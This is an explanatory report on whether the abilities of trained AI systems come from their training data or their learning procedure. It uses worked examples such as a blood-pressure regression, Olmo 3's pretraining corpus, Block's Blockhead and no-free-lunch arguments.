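# Training data or learning procedure: where the intelligence of learned systems comes from

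## What goes into a trained system

Machine learning is a way of making computer programs from examples instead of writing out the rules by hand. Engineers supply data and a method for learning from it, and a computer uses both to produce a program called a model. The best-known models are language models, which are behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and learn from trillions of words, most of them written by people. If such a model solves a problem that nobody has set before, should the credit go to the people whose writing it learned from, the learning method, or the model itself?

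*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems collected from theoretical physicists. The agents were language models with tools such as web search and the ability to run code. The best one, built on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, got 49 right. One problem asks for the "Page time" of a particular arrangement in a four-dimensional spacetime, a quantity from the theory of how information leaves black holes. A published paper had done a similar calculation in five dimensions. Solving the problem requires understanding that paper, reworking its equations for four dimensions and solving them numerically, with care near the points where they are hard to solve accurately. A physicist who co-wrote that paper needed about a day to do this.

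Chandra and colleagues cannot rule out that an answer leaked, because the physicists had already solved the problems they set, some of them with help from AI. But as far as the researchers could tell, no public text contained the answers when they ran the test. The test was also limited to what they call "turn-the-crank" problems, which extend a known result using known techniques.

### A line through twenty people

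A much smaller example has the same parts. Piedrafita Arilla, in *Simple Linear Regression and Correlation*, a set of teaching slides, lists the ages and blood pressures of 20 people and fits a straight line to them. The method is least squares. For any candidate line, take each person's actual blood pressure, subtract the line's prediction, square the difference and add up the squares. The best line is the one with the smallest total. For these 20 people it is

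blood pressure = 112.32 + 0.4451 × age,

in the usual units, millimetres of mercury. Nobody in the table is 40, yet the line gives a prediction for a 40-year-old, about 130.

The table is the data, least squares is the **learning procedure**, and the line is the **model**. A learning procedure is whatever turns the data into a model. For larger systems, this report calls the data the **corpus**, meaning the body of human-made text, games, images or other records on which a system trains.

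The model consists of two numbers, the slope and intercept of the line, and is distinct from both the data and the learning procedure. The table cannot be rebuilt from these numbers. For example, two of the people are 46, with blood pressures of 132 and 128, but the line gives 132.8 for both. The procedure, least squares, contains nothing about blood pressure and could also be used to fit house prices to floor areas.

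A different procedure applied to the same table produces a different model. One such procedure copies the blood pressure of whoever is nearest in age, averaging any ties. For a 40-year-old, it averages the two people aged 43 and predicts 129, almost the same as the line. For a 100-year-old, it averages the two oldest people in the table, both aged 70, and predicts 145, while the line predicts 157. There is no data above age 70 to show which prediction is better. The assumption that blood pressure keeps rising in a straight line came from whoever chose the method. Researchers call a built-in preference for some generalisations over others that fit the data equally well an **inductive bias**, and every learning procedure has one.

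Fleuret's lecture *The Path to AI* also starts from ages and blood pressures, and it puts the example under the heading "Stupid learning leads to smart models". Least squares is a few lines of arithmetic, but its result is useful.

### From the line to a language model

A neural network is a formula of the same general kind, with many more adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. The line has two, while a large language model has billions. The network's design, called its architecture, determines how the weights combine with the input to give an output. Most language models use an architecture called the transformer, which lets the calculation at each point in a text draw on everything before it.

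Training needs a target, and for language models the main one is next-word prediction. Strictly, the model predicts the next token, which may be a word or a piece of one. GPT-4, for example, splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics" (Millière and Buckner, 2024, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*). The model reads a stretch of text from the corpus and gives a probability to every possible next token. The loss, which measures how bad the prediction was, is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the text is "The cat is on the mat" and the model gave "mat" a probability of 0.25, the loss at that point is 1.39. At a probability of 0.5 it would be 0.69, and at 1 it would be zero.

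A formula gives the best two numbers for a straight line in one step. Networks have no such formula, so the computer finds good weights by gradient descent. The weights start out random. For each one, the computer works out whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. That rate is the gradient. The computer then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process with more text. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy gives a toy calculation in *microgpt*. Let *L* = *a* × *b* + *a*, with *a* = 2 and *b* = 3. Raising *a* by 0.001 raises *L* by about 0.004, so the gradient for *a* is 4, and reducing *a* slightly lowers *L*. Training a language model repeats this for billions of weights over a very large number of steps. The optimiser is the part of the program that decides the size and direction of each step.

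Karpathy wrote *microgpt* to show that the whole process fits in 200 lines of code. It trains a network with 4,192 weights on a list of about 32,000 first names. The 27 possible tokens are the letters of the alphabet and a marker for the start or end of a name, so guessing uniformly gives each a probability of 1/27 and a loss of about 3.3. After 1,000 steps, with one name at each step, the loss falls to about 2.37. This corresponds to a typical probability of about 9% for the correct token, compared with under 4% for guessing. The program can then generate new names such as "kamon", "vialan" and "karia".

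Karpathy points out that changing the corpus from names to a list of cities makes the same code learn to produce city names. He adds that changing the procedure, by training for longer or with more weights, improves the results on the original names.

### Pretraining and what follows it

Most companies keep their training data private, but the Allen Institute for AI, a research institute, does not. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the development of the institute's Olmo 3 models from start to finish. The first and largest stage is **pretraining**, in which the network learns to predict text. Its corpus holds 5.93 trillion tokens from 3.87 billion documents. Web pages supply 76% of the tokens, academic documents about 14% and computer code about 7%. Wikipedia and Wikibooks together supply 0.04%.

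People and programs extensively shaped that corpus before training began. The team started with 252.6 billion web documents. Filters for spam, language and poor formatting removed about 85% of them, and removing duplicates cut the remainder by three quarters. The team also used machine learning to choose the proportions of different sources and topics. It trained many small models on different mixtures, tested each one, and used the scores to predict which mixture would work best. People who count this selection as part of the corpus will divide the credit differently from people who count it as part of the procedure, even if they agree on everything else.

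Pretraining the larger Olmo 3 model, including two shorter follow-on stages on more specialised text, took about 47 days, mostly on 1,024 graphics processors. The result is a **base model**, which continues documents. Continuing a document can be enough to perform a task the model was not specifically trained for. Fleuret gives a base model a few statements, each followed by its subject ("water boils at 100 degrees", then "physics"; "the square root of two is irrational", then "mathematics"), and ends with an unlabelled statement about gravity. The most likely continuation is "physics", so the model has classified the statement by subject.

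Developers then train the base model further to turn it into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, as Karpathy describes it, they replace the documents with curated conversations and train the model in the same way. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses, each response gets a score, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. In the version that Millière and Buckner describe, workers rank several responses to the same prompt, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and its predictions serve as the scores. For mathematics and code, a program can often check the answer directly. With either kind of score, the model learns from text it produced itself, though the prompts and the scoring standard come from outside.

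These later stages can change a model's scores a great deal. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Ettinger and colleagues report 43.8% for the larger Olmo 3 base model and 96.2% for the strongest reasoning model they made from it. The gap does not measure the effect of reinforcement learning alone, because the two figures come from different test suites and the later stages added new worked examples as well as rewards. Since "the model" can refer to the system at any of these stages, a claim about a **capability**, a task that a system can do reliably, has to specify the stage of training.

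The corpus, procedure and model are separate objects in Olmo 3, as they were in the example of the twenty blood pressures, and anyone can download all three for Olmo 3. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) announces a similar release for another language model, with the data mixtures, the training code and the weights from every main stage. The corpus is much larger than the model. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the Olmo 3 pretraining text at 23.7 terabytes. The larger Olmo 3 model has 32 billion weights, which take up 64 gigabytes at two bytes each, or about 0.3% of the size of the text. A model can reproduce some passages word for word, but it is too small to hold the whole corpus.

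After training, the weights normally stay fixed. When somebody types in a physics problem, the answer comes from the model, the prompt and any tools, and the corpus and training code play no further part. To test this, Chandra and colleagues ran their agents a second time without web search. GPT-6 Astra still solved 46 of the 50 problems, and the researchers infer that leading models have memorised large parts of the physics literature.

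### Three questions in one

"Where is the intelligence?" can mean at least three things, and people who seem to disagree are sometimes answering different ones.

One question is where the information came from. For the line, it clearly came from measurements of twenty people, and least squares could not have produced the figure of 0.4451 without them. For the Page time problem, the five-dimensional equations came from the physicists who published them, but the final number came from a new calculation. Whether a calculation can add information to what it starts from is disputed.

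Another question is what caused the capability. We can find out by changing one thing, keeping the rest fixed and seeing what happens, as with the two rules for predicting blood pressure. The answer may differ from the answer about information. Two weaker agents in the physics test, running on Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, had web access and used formulas from the same published paper, but they applied the five-dimensional versions to the four-dimensional problem and got it wrong. Access to the paper alone therefore cannot explain the stronger agent's success. The actual cause is harder to establish because the models differ in both corpus and procedure.

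The third question is which object deserves to be called intelligent. Nobody calls the blood pressure line intelligent, although it gives sensible predictions for people who are not in the table. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a more troubling case, in which a large and clever team spends years writing a good reply to everything anyone might say to a machine, and the machine only looks the replies up. Anyone talking to it would take it for an intelligent adult. Millière and Buckner report a consensus among philosophers that the machine, now usually called Blockhead, would not be intelligent, because intelligence depends on how a system arrives at its responses as well as on what they are. They treat the claim that language models are Blockheads as the default hypothesis, but argue that the evidence is against it, because the models can blend patterns from their training data flexibly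 enough to produce new outputs.

People supplied Blockhead's replies, but people also supplied everything a physics student learned from textbooks, and examiners still credit the student. Knowing where the information came from is therefore not enough to determine who or what is intelligent.

### Three views

The **corpus view** is that a model mostly extracts intelligence already present in its corpus. James Betker gave a blunt version in his 2023 blog post *the it in ai models is the dataset*, writing that model behaviour is "determined by your dataset, nothing else."

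The **procedure view** is that the learning procedure makes a model intelligent, and data is its raw material. Supporters often refer to "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 blog post by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. According to a summary in Communications of the ACM, Sutton argued that AI has succeeded over its history when it has exploited the available computing power.

The **joint view** is that data and procedure work together, so we can divide credit between them only relative to a stated comparison, such as the same procedure with half the corpus or the same corpus with a different network.

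## The view that the intelligence is in the corpus

The mildest version of the corpus view is that a model could do nothing without the people whose work it learned from, which hardly anyone disputes. The strongest is that the corpus alone determines what a model does. Most defenders hold something in between, so evidence against one version may not count against another.

### Lovelace's engine

In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a programmable mechanical calculator that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and that it could do whatever people knew how to order it to do.

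In the same notes, Lovelace makes the less famous point that nobody needs to have worked out a formula before giving it to the engine, as long as they know the series of operations to go through. Her main example was the Bernoulli numbers, an endless sequence of fractions in which each one follows from those before it. Twenty-five instruction cards were enough to calculate as much of the sequence as anyone wanted. Lovelace also thought the engine could remove errors from calculations on which people disagreed. Astronomers had published competing values for about 295 numbers describing irregularities in the Moon's motion, and the values agreed exactly for only 101.

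People would have written every instruction in the engine, but the engine would have computed the thousandth Bernoulli number. "Everything it knows came from us" is true of such a machine, but it may still be able to do things we have not done, because a few known rules can have endless consequences that nobody has worked out.

Anyone who wants to apply Lovelace's remark to a language model has to find the human instructions in the corpus, because the training code doesn't contain them. The people who write that code could not write down the steps for solving a physics problem the model solves, and the code contains nothing about physics.

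### Block's machine

The human contribution is easy to find in Blockhead, an imaginary machine that looks up replies its makers wrote in advance. Block describes it in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. Programmers list every conversation that people could type in an hour in which at least one side's contributions are sensible. When someone types sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. If the person then types C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them.

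Block concludes that this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that the intelligence it exhibits belongs to its programmers. If it makes a clever pun, a programmer had already thought of that pun for that conversation.

The table would be too large to build. Block takes an old estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words, supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and assumes that an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences. That gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, conversations, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. A smaller version, which stores only one reply to each thing the person might say, still needs about 10⁷⁵⁰ entries if the person types half of the sentences.

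This does not affect Block's argument, which is about the concept of intelligence and needs only a logically possible machine. A later reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but argues that its linguistic behaviour shows this, whatever goes on inside it.

Blockhead's size matters much more to anyone who offers it as a picture of a language model. Block credits Blockhead's intelligence to its programmers because they thought of every reply. Even a corpus of trillions of tokens could not contain a reply for every conversation. A system that copes with whatever people type must therefore produce most of its replies without looking them up, and no programmer thought of those replies.

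Block suggests a smaller machine that stores a modest number of conversations and uses tricks for everything else. The tricks would resemble those in Joseph Weizenbaum's program from the 1960s, which imitated a psychiatrist. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", the program picked out the word "father" and asked what else came to mind about him. A language model might be an enormous hybrid of this kind. The thought experiment cannot settle whether it is, so researchers have to study how models work and where they fail.

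Block also rejects the objection that this reasoning would credit every machine's intelligence to its designers. If people build a machine with general mechanisms for learning and solving problems, Block argues, its intelligence is its own, just as ours is our own even though our parents did a great deal to produce it. A machine's intelligence is not its own when it merely echoes someone else's. Block's example is Jones, who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Since language models learn, Block's argument implies that their intelligence belongs to the corpus only to the extent that their answers are echoes.

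### Reasoning that people left in their writing

*Why Are LLMs Smart?*, a post by the technology writer Kevin Kelly on his blog The Technium, describes how a corpus could hold intelligence as well as facts. A grammar book is enough to build a sentence, but a paragraph takes logic, and a scientific paper has the structure of an argument from evidence. The order of people's words therefore reflects some of their thinking, which a model picks up by learning to continue the text. Kelly does not expect this to be enough for the leaps of insight that people make. He suspects those will need algorithms that keep learning, or a different design altogether.

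Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2025), in *How important is language for human-like intelligence?*, find the same kind of inheritance in single words. Almost everyone can learn words for numbers, though very few people could invent them. People without number words struggle to represent exact quantities, even when everyone around them counts. Every language contains thousands of these ready-made abstractions. A powerful enough learner that gets good at predicting text has to learn them, along with a good deal about the world the writers were describing.

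Lupyan and colleagues propose testing this by comparing networks trained on language with networks trained only on other kinds of data. They predict that networks without language could match the intelligence of other animals, but would struggle with analogies and with working out what somebody else is thinking. If such a network did both well, their claim about language would be wrong.

Their existing evidence comes largely from people. Deaf children who have had no contact with a conventional sign language have difficulty with spatial reasoning and with understanding other people's beliefs. Adults who lose language after a stroke do worse on some nonverbal reasoning tests. But the neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues have found that the brain's language areas are not active when people work with numbers or think about other minds, and they conclude that thought is independent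 of language. Lupyan and colleagues answer that language can shape how thinking develops even if adults process the two in different parts of the brain.

The words "powerful enough" in their claim are important to the question of credit, because the abstractions may all be in the corpus and a learner can still fail to extract them. Millière and Buckner describe an older method that represents each word as a fixed list of numbers and a sentence as the average of its words' lists. This method treats "a law book" and "a book law" as identical because averaging loses the word order that was in the text.

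Lupyan and colleagues write that the intelligence of language models depends on the mental work of countless people. They say the same of human intelligence, and they do not use the argument to belittle the models.

### Models as cultural technologies

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), the political scientist Henry Farrell, the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik and their co-authors treat models and people differently. They place language models alongside writing, print and libraries, which let people use what others have found out. They also compare models to markets. A price condenses what a great many producers and buyers know, and a shopper can act on the price without having that knowledge. In their account, somebody who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants and millions of other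 letter writers. They write that the algorithms "are not really the key to the models' success."

This account allows for new results. Farrell and colleagues expect that models could find patterns across human knowledge that no individual can see. They think models lack the ability to act on a changing world, build new theories of it, and revise those theories when the evidence contradicts them. They accept that some future artificial system might do this, but say that making current models larger will not produce one.

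*Imitation versus Innovation* (Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik, 2023) reports the experiments behind this contrast. In one set of problems, people have to do something without the usual tool, such as hold a hot cup of coffee without a cardboard sleeve. They choose between a coffee lid, which is associated with the sleeve but does not help; a plant pot, which looks quite different but would work; and a succulent, which is irrelevant. In a separate task, they say which object "goes best" with the sleeve. The researchers count this task as imitation because it needs only familiar associations.

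| | Goes with the usual tool | Would do the job |
|---|---|---|
| 42 children aged three to seven | 88.4% | 85.2% |
| 30 adults | 84.9% | 95.7% |

The language models in the study, including GPT-3.5 and an early Claude, did almost as well as people at the association task. They were much worse at finding a substitute tool, and tended to choose the lid again.

The other experiments used a "blicket detector", a virtual machine that lights up and plays music when certain blocks, called blickets, are on it. Sometimes one blicket is enough, and sometimes it takes a combination. Four-year-olds who could play freely with the machine worked out which blocks were blickets. The researchers then described the children's trials to several language models in words and asked, for example, whether the red block was a blicket. The models struggled, and so did systems trained by trial and reward.

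These results describe models from 2022 and 2023, and the language models ran no trials of their own. Agents today can run code, look at the result and try something else, so they may do better.

A model's successes are harder to interpret. Yiu and colleagues suggest that an ability a model has can probably be acquired by imitation, and that one it lacks may require contact with the world. By that rule, a model's choice of the plant pot would count as evidence that imitation is enough for finding new tools, and never as evidence that the model had innovated. To make the account refutable, its defenders have to name in advance a task that imitation cannot achieve. The blicket detector is a good candidate, because the researchers invented both the machine and the word, and no text could reveal which blocks work. If a model could experiment on unfamiliar machines of this sort and learn their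 rules as readily as a four-year-old, that would be strong evidence against the account.

### Collaboration with the authors

In a 2023 New Yorker essay, "There Is No A.I.", the computer scientist Jaron Lanier argued that the technology is a new form of collaboration between people, and that systems should keep track of whose work mattered most to an output so that those people can be credited and paid. In *AI as Social Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi similarly write that a language model creates social relations between its users and the people who wrote its corpus, although the users have the illusion of dealing only with a machine. They add that someone with access to both the model and the corpus can trace an output back to individual texts.

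Tracing would make Lanier's claim testable. Suppose researchers identified a few hundred people whose writing mattered most to a useful answer, and a model trained without that writing could no longer give the answer. Those people would have a good case for credit. But if researchers could leave out any few hundred authors, or any few million, and the model gave the same answer, it would depend on human writing in general, and no particular person could claim a share of the credit.

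Even a successful trace shows only that the answer depended on a text, and two agents in the physics test had the right text and still failed. Block compares Blockhead with a two-way radio, which also gives sensible replies, but only because someone at the other end hears the question. Blockhead's programmers never hear it, and neither do the people who wrote the texts in a corpus. Lanier is right that these writers contributed, but "collaboration" is an odd word for work that none of them knew about.

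### Parrots and blurry copies

A harsher version of the corpus view is that a model's output is little more than a rearranged or degraded copy. In 2021 the linguist Emily Bender and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots". They meant that a model strings together pieces of language from its training data based on how likely the pieces are to combine, without reference to meaning. In 2023 the science fiction writer Ted Chiang compared ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG of the web. A JPEG file saves space by discarding detail from a picture, and software fills the gaps with an approximation. Chiang argued that ChatGPT does much the same with text, and that it looks cleverer than a system that quotes because it paraphrases.

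Chiang also argued that good enough compression requires finding the rule behind the examples being compressed. The smallest version of a file of a million arithmetic problems with their answers would probably be a calculator program, and to write one you would have to work out the rules of arithmetic. As evidence that language models had not done so, Chiang pointed to OpenAI's GPT-3, which got nearly all two-digit sums right but only about 10% of five-digit ones.

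Those errors may also come partly from how the procedure splits text into tokens. Millière and Buckner note that GPT-3 takes in "940" as one token but splits "941" into "9" and "41", and they think this explains much of the trouble that language models have with long numbers. If they are right, the errors are weaker evidence about whether the model was copying.

Networks do copy their training data, and can memorise millions of randomly labelled examples, where there is no rule to find. Millière and Buckner compare a model that has seen a test during training to a student who finds the answer key online. A good test therefore needs answers that no text contains. The unpublished physics problems seem to have met that condition, and retrieval could explain the best agent's near-perfect score only if nearly all the answers had leaked.

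A defender can still say that the model blended patterns from several texts. Millière and Buckner agree that models do this, but they draw the opposite conclusion. They point out that many empiricist philosophers have held that flexible copying of abstract patterns from experience could also be the basis of human intelligence and creativity. If "copying" includes reworking a five-dimensional calculation for four dimensions, it no longer distinguishes the models from a physicist.

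### Betker's convergence claim

James Betker's claim is the strongest, because it leaves the learning procedure no influence on the result. Betker had spent nearly a year training generative models at OpenAI when he wrote *the it in ai models is the dataset*. He reported that almost any model with enough weights and training time ends up behaving the same way when trained on the same dataset. For example, large image generators with quite different architectures produced the same images. He concluded that a name like "ChatGPT" or "Claude" refers to a dataset. The post gives no measurements, but there is a mathematical reason to expect roughly this result.

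Suppose a stretch of text occurs many times in a corpus, followed by "mat" three quarters of the time and "sofa" the rest. If a model gives "mat" a probability of *p* and "sofa" the remainder, its average loss is

−0.75 ln *p* − 0.25 ln(1 − *p*).

The loss is 0.69 at *p* = 0.5 and 0.65 at *p* = 0.9. It is lowest, at 0.56, when *p* = 0.75, exactly the proportion in the corpus. Any network that is flexible enough and trains for long enough on this objective will approach *p* = 0.75, whatever its architecture.

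But this works only for text that the corpus contains many times. Most questions people ask a model are new, and for those the corpus has no proportion to match. The model's answer then depends on its inductive bias, which is how it generalises from similar text. For example, the two rules for predicting blood pressure almost agreed within the range of ages in the table but diverged far outside it. Betker may well have seen real convergence among networks that had similar biases and were given requests similar to their training data.

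Researchers could test his claim by training two large networks of different designs on the same corpus until neither improves, then comparing them on unfamiliar problems. Lasting differences would refute it. His claim also depends on "enough" weights and training time, which are parts of the learning procedure. A design that needs a thousand times more of them to reach the same point may never get there in practice.

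### The view in 2026

In an August 2025 post quoted in *LLMs as cultural technologies* (2025), Farrell granted that the models had improved on various measures but still held to the cultural-technology account. In their 2026 article, Farrell and Shalizi describe language models as simplified summaries of their corpora, trained further to make them more useful. They argue that such models should do worse with "anything genuinely novel", because a statistical model optimized for good average performance loses some accuracy in rare situations.

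In *What Children Can Do and AI Can't*, Gopnik (2026) uses stories to make the case. According to the Templeton Foundation, Gopnik thinks the right story for current AI is the folk tale of stone soup, not the legend of the golem, a clay figure that comes to life and, in many versions, escapes control. In the folk tale, travellers promise a village soup made from a stone, and the villagers end up supplying all the food. For Gopnik, the algorithm is the stone, and the people who wrote the text and rated the answers are the villagers. A supporter of the procedure view would reply that the ingredients also needed a pot and a fire to become soup.

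Gopnik's article appeared in July and Farrell and Shalizi's in May, months before the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. That result prompted Cutts (2026) to write about how AI is changing mathematics, in *AI is turning math into a science*. The writer Venkatesh Rao responds more directly to the year's mathematics in *Commodity Intelligence*, which discusses an earlier result, OpenAI's proof that settled a problem Paul Erdős posed in about 1946. Rao accepts that the proof may have been beyond human mathematicians. But they had spent eighty years making the problem familiar, and Rao argues that AI is reliable on knowledge that people have thoroughly digested and fragile on knowledge that is still raw. Mathematicians could be said to have made the Riemann hypothesis familiar too, since it dates from 1859.

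This argument is good support for the claim that the material came from people, but weaker support for the claim that the intelligence did, because mathematicians had the same eighty years of work and had not found the proof. Rao could reply that no mathematician has read as much of that work as a model has. The corpus would then still be the source of the advantage, but only for a learner able to absorb it all.

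Rao's distinction implies that models should do well on old problems with a large literature and badly on problems built from ideas that are still new. The physics test cannot check this because it left out problems built from new ideas. A better test would give a model and a group of experts the same short introduction to concepts that mathematicians invented after the model's training ended.

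## The view that the learning procedure supplies the intelligence

Supporters of the procedure view agree that a language model needs its corpus. Some attribute the intelligence of language models to how they are trained on that corpus. Others, including Richard Sutton and the computer scientist David Silver, make their case about learning in general and think language models learn in the wrong way.

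### The same data with different methods

A library holds much of the text a language model learned from, but it cannot answer a question. A reader has to find the right books, understand them and work out the answer. A language model does some of that work itself. This ability cannot come from the text alone, because the library has the same text.

An older kind of program predicts text by counting. It looks up the last few words of a passage in the corpus and picks whatever followed them most often. This works for common phrases but fails for new sentences, and most sentences are new. English has about 10¹⁵ sensible twenty-word sentences, by the estimate Block used, and the 5.93 trillion tokens of the Olmo 3 corpus have room for fewer than one in 3,000 of them. A counting program therefore has to fall back on the last two or three words, and its text drifts off the subject. A transformer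 trained on the same corpus can continue a sentence that nobody has written before.

Image recognition gives a cleaner comparison, because researchers tried competing methods on the same pictures. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet beat its rivals by a wide margin on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Ilya Sutskever, one of its three creators, explained the thinking behind it in a conversation with Nvidia's Jensen Huang, which Alan Thompson published as an edited transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023). Before AlexNet, most researchers preferred methods with an elegant theory. Sutskever thought those methods could not represent a good solution, however anyone configured them. He thought a large, deep network could, and that it only needed enough data and computing power to find one.

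AlexNet belongs to a family of networks that dates from the 1980s, but datasets have grown greatly since then. Fleuret lists a standard set of 60,000 images from 1998, ImageNet's 1.2 million in 2012, and a set of 5.85 billion in 2022. Text collections grew from the equivalent of 40 books in 2013 to the equivalent of 12 million books in 2020. A supporter of the corpus view can say that a good procedure achieved little for two decades until people had collected and labelled enough pictures. But computing power, which is part of the procedure, also grew over those years, so this history does not separate the effect of the data from that of the procedure.

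The library comparison also works in reverse. Before training, Karpathy's small network has the whole procedure available to it and produces random letters.

### Why data never settle a generalisation

Mitchell (1980), in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*, argued that a program can never generalize to cases it has not seen from its examples alone. It also needs a bias, which Mitchell defined as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the examples (quoted in Gordon and desJardins).

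Suppose three switches control a lamp. Each switch can be up or down, so there are eight possible settings. A rule assigns "on" or "off" to each setting, so there are 2⁸, or 256, possible rules. Somebody tries five of the settings and looks for a rule that fits the results.

| A B C | Lamp | Rule 1: A is up | Rule 2: at least two are up | Rule 3: A and B are both up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 | off | off | off | off |
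| 0 0 1 | off | off | off | off |
| 0 1 0 | off | off | off | off |
| 1 1 0 | on | on | on | on |
| 1 1 1 | on | on | on | on |
| 0 1 1 | not tried | off | on | off |
| 1 0 0 | not tried | on | off | off |
| 1 0 1 | not tried | on | on | off |

All three rules fit everything the person has seen, but they differ on every remaining setting. Five other rules also fit, because each observation halves the number of possible rules, so five observations cut 256 to eight. Those eight rules cover every possible combination of outcomes for the three untried settings. At each of these settings, the lamp is on under four rules and off under the other four, so a learner that gave each rule an equal vote would reach a tie. Trying two more settings would not settle the last one, because the two rules left would differ on it.

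A common way to break the tie is Occam's razor, which the university slides *Inductive Bias* describe as a preference for the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Which hypothesis is simplest depends on the language used to state it. "A is up" seems simpler because it mentions only one switch, but "at least two are up" would be just as simple in a language with a short word for it. The choice of language is a further bias, and the five observations do not determine it.

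In 1996 the physicist and computer scientist David Wolpert proved a general result of this kind, one of several now known as no-free-lunch theorems. If every possible rule is equally likely, and we test learners only on cases they have not seen, all learners have the same average score. The lamp is small enough to check. Whatever a learner predicts for the three untried settings, one of the eight rules agrees with all three predictions, three rules agree with two, three agree with one, and one agrees with none. The average is

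(3 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0) / 8 = 1.5 correct out of 3.

A learner that follows Occam's razor gets 1.5, and so does one that always predicts the opposite.

Some learners can still be better than others in practice, because the theorem's average gives every rule the same weight, and almost all rules have no pattern. With ten switches there are about 10³⁰⁸ rules, and for nearly all of them the shortest description is little shorter than a list of all 1,024 answers. Real lamps, languages and planets follow much more orderly rules, so a learner that prefers orderly rules can do better than others on almost everything it meets. The theorem does not determine where this preference comes from. A programmer may build it in, or the learner may acquire it from earlier data, as an electrician who has wired many lamps expects one switch to be enough to control the next.

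Network designs have biases of this sort. Fleuret explains that a convolution, the main operation in networks like AlexNet, does the same calculation at every position in an image. This suits photographs, where an edge or an eye can appear anywhere, but it suits translation less well, where related words can be far apart. In Fleuret's example, the last word of a French sentence, "ramassée" ("picked up"), has to agree with "pomme" ("apple") at the start. Attention, the mechanism that transformers use, can carry information between such distant words.

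AlexNet's creators added another bias through the data. They cropped each photograph at many positions and mirrored it, which made the training set 2,048 times larger, according to a page of their paper that Fleuret reproduces. Without these copies, the network fitted its training pictures too closely and did worse on new ones. The copies added no new photographs, but the network learned from them to recognize a cat even when the image was shifted or mirrored.

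The need for a bias is the most certain part of the procedure view, because it follows from logic. It is less clear how much of a system's intelligence comes from the bias. Counting the cases that the bias settles is a poor measure, because a single simple preference can settle all the unseen cases at once. In the lamp example, observation supplied five of the eight answers and the bias supplied three. By the same count, almost all of a language model's intelligence would come from its bias, since the model has seen almost none of the passages that people could write.

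Supporters of the corpus view can also point out that most developers use similar transformers, with similar biases. These biases help explain why language models generalise at all, but they cannot explain why one model is good at chemistry and another with the same design but different data is not. This argument is a more defensible version of Betker's claim.

### Predicting text can be harder than writing it

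The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting human text can be harder than writing it, so a system trained on that text is not necessarily limited to its writers' intelligence. Suppose a web page lists products of two primes, each followed by the primes themselves. The person who wrote the line "8,633, 89, 97" could pick 89 and 97 and multiply them. A model that processes the line from left to right gets 8,633 first and has to factor it to predict what comes next. For large enough primes, multiplying is still easy, but nobody knows a practical way to find the factors on an ordinary computer.

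Much ordinary text has the same feature. Scientists write a results section by reporting what happened in their experiment, but a model would have to predict the experiment's outcome to predict that section. Making a mistake takes no effort, but predicting which one somebody will make takes a good understanding of that person. Writers may also spend days on a passage that the model has to predict with a fixed amount of calculation per token. Yudkowsky concluded that predicting text is harder than being a human, and that a system that became good at it would probably not think as people do.

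Sutskever gave a simpler example in the conversation with Huang. On the last page of a complicated detective novel, the detective gathers everyone together and says "the criminal is", and the next word is a name. Sutskever argued that a model that gets better at predicting that name must be getting better at understanding the plot. Other researchers have since formalized a related point mathematically.

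These examples show that the training objective keeps rewarding improvement beyond human level, but not that training produces the improvement. For training to produce it, the network must be able to represent the skill, gradient descent must be able to find it, and the reward must be large enough to affect what the network learns.

Solving one murder mystery reduces a language model's loss very little. Suppose the novel has 100,000 tokens and the model's average loss is 2 per token, for a total of 200,000. If there are five suspects and the model guesses evenly between them, its loss at the criminal's name is −ln 0.2, or 1.61. If it is certain and correct, the loss is zero, so solving the mystery reduces the total by less than 0.001%. The model can get the same reduction by remembering a plot summary from elsewhere in the corpus, and part of it by learning that novelists rarely choose the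 obvious suspect. But the ability to follow motives and evidence also helps with court reports, histories and letters, so the small reductions add up.

Models have learned some things that would help them predict text but not others. GPT-3's objective rewarded correct arithmetic whenever a sum appeared in its corpus, but the model still got most five-digit sums wrong. Yudkowsky does not expect models to factor products of large primes either. But Sutskever described an early OpenAI network trained only to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, in which the researchers found a single unit that tracked whether a review was positive or negative. He added that networks trained only on text learn that red is closer to orange than to blue.

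In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever went further and suggested asking a good enough model what a person with great insight and wisdom would do. Even if no such person exists, the model might extrapolate from the data of ordinary people. That could work, but like the blood pressure line above age 70, it relies on inductive bias, because text by ordinary people fits many ideas of what a wiser person would say.

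One reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* complained that the essay does not fully support its title, because a model trained on a prediction task is not necessarily a predictor in some deeper sense. The reviewer also thought that what prediction alone could achieve already had little practical importance by 2024, because developers had added so many other kinds of training.

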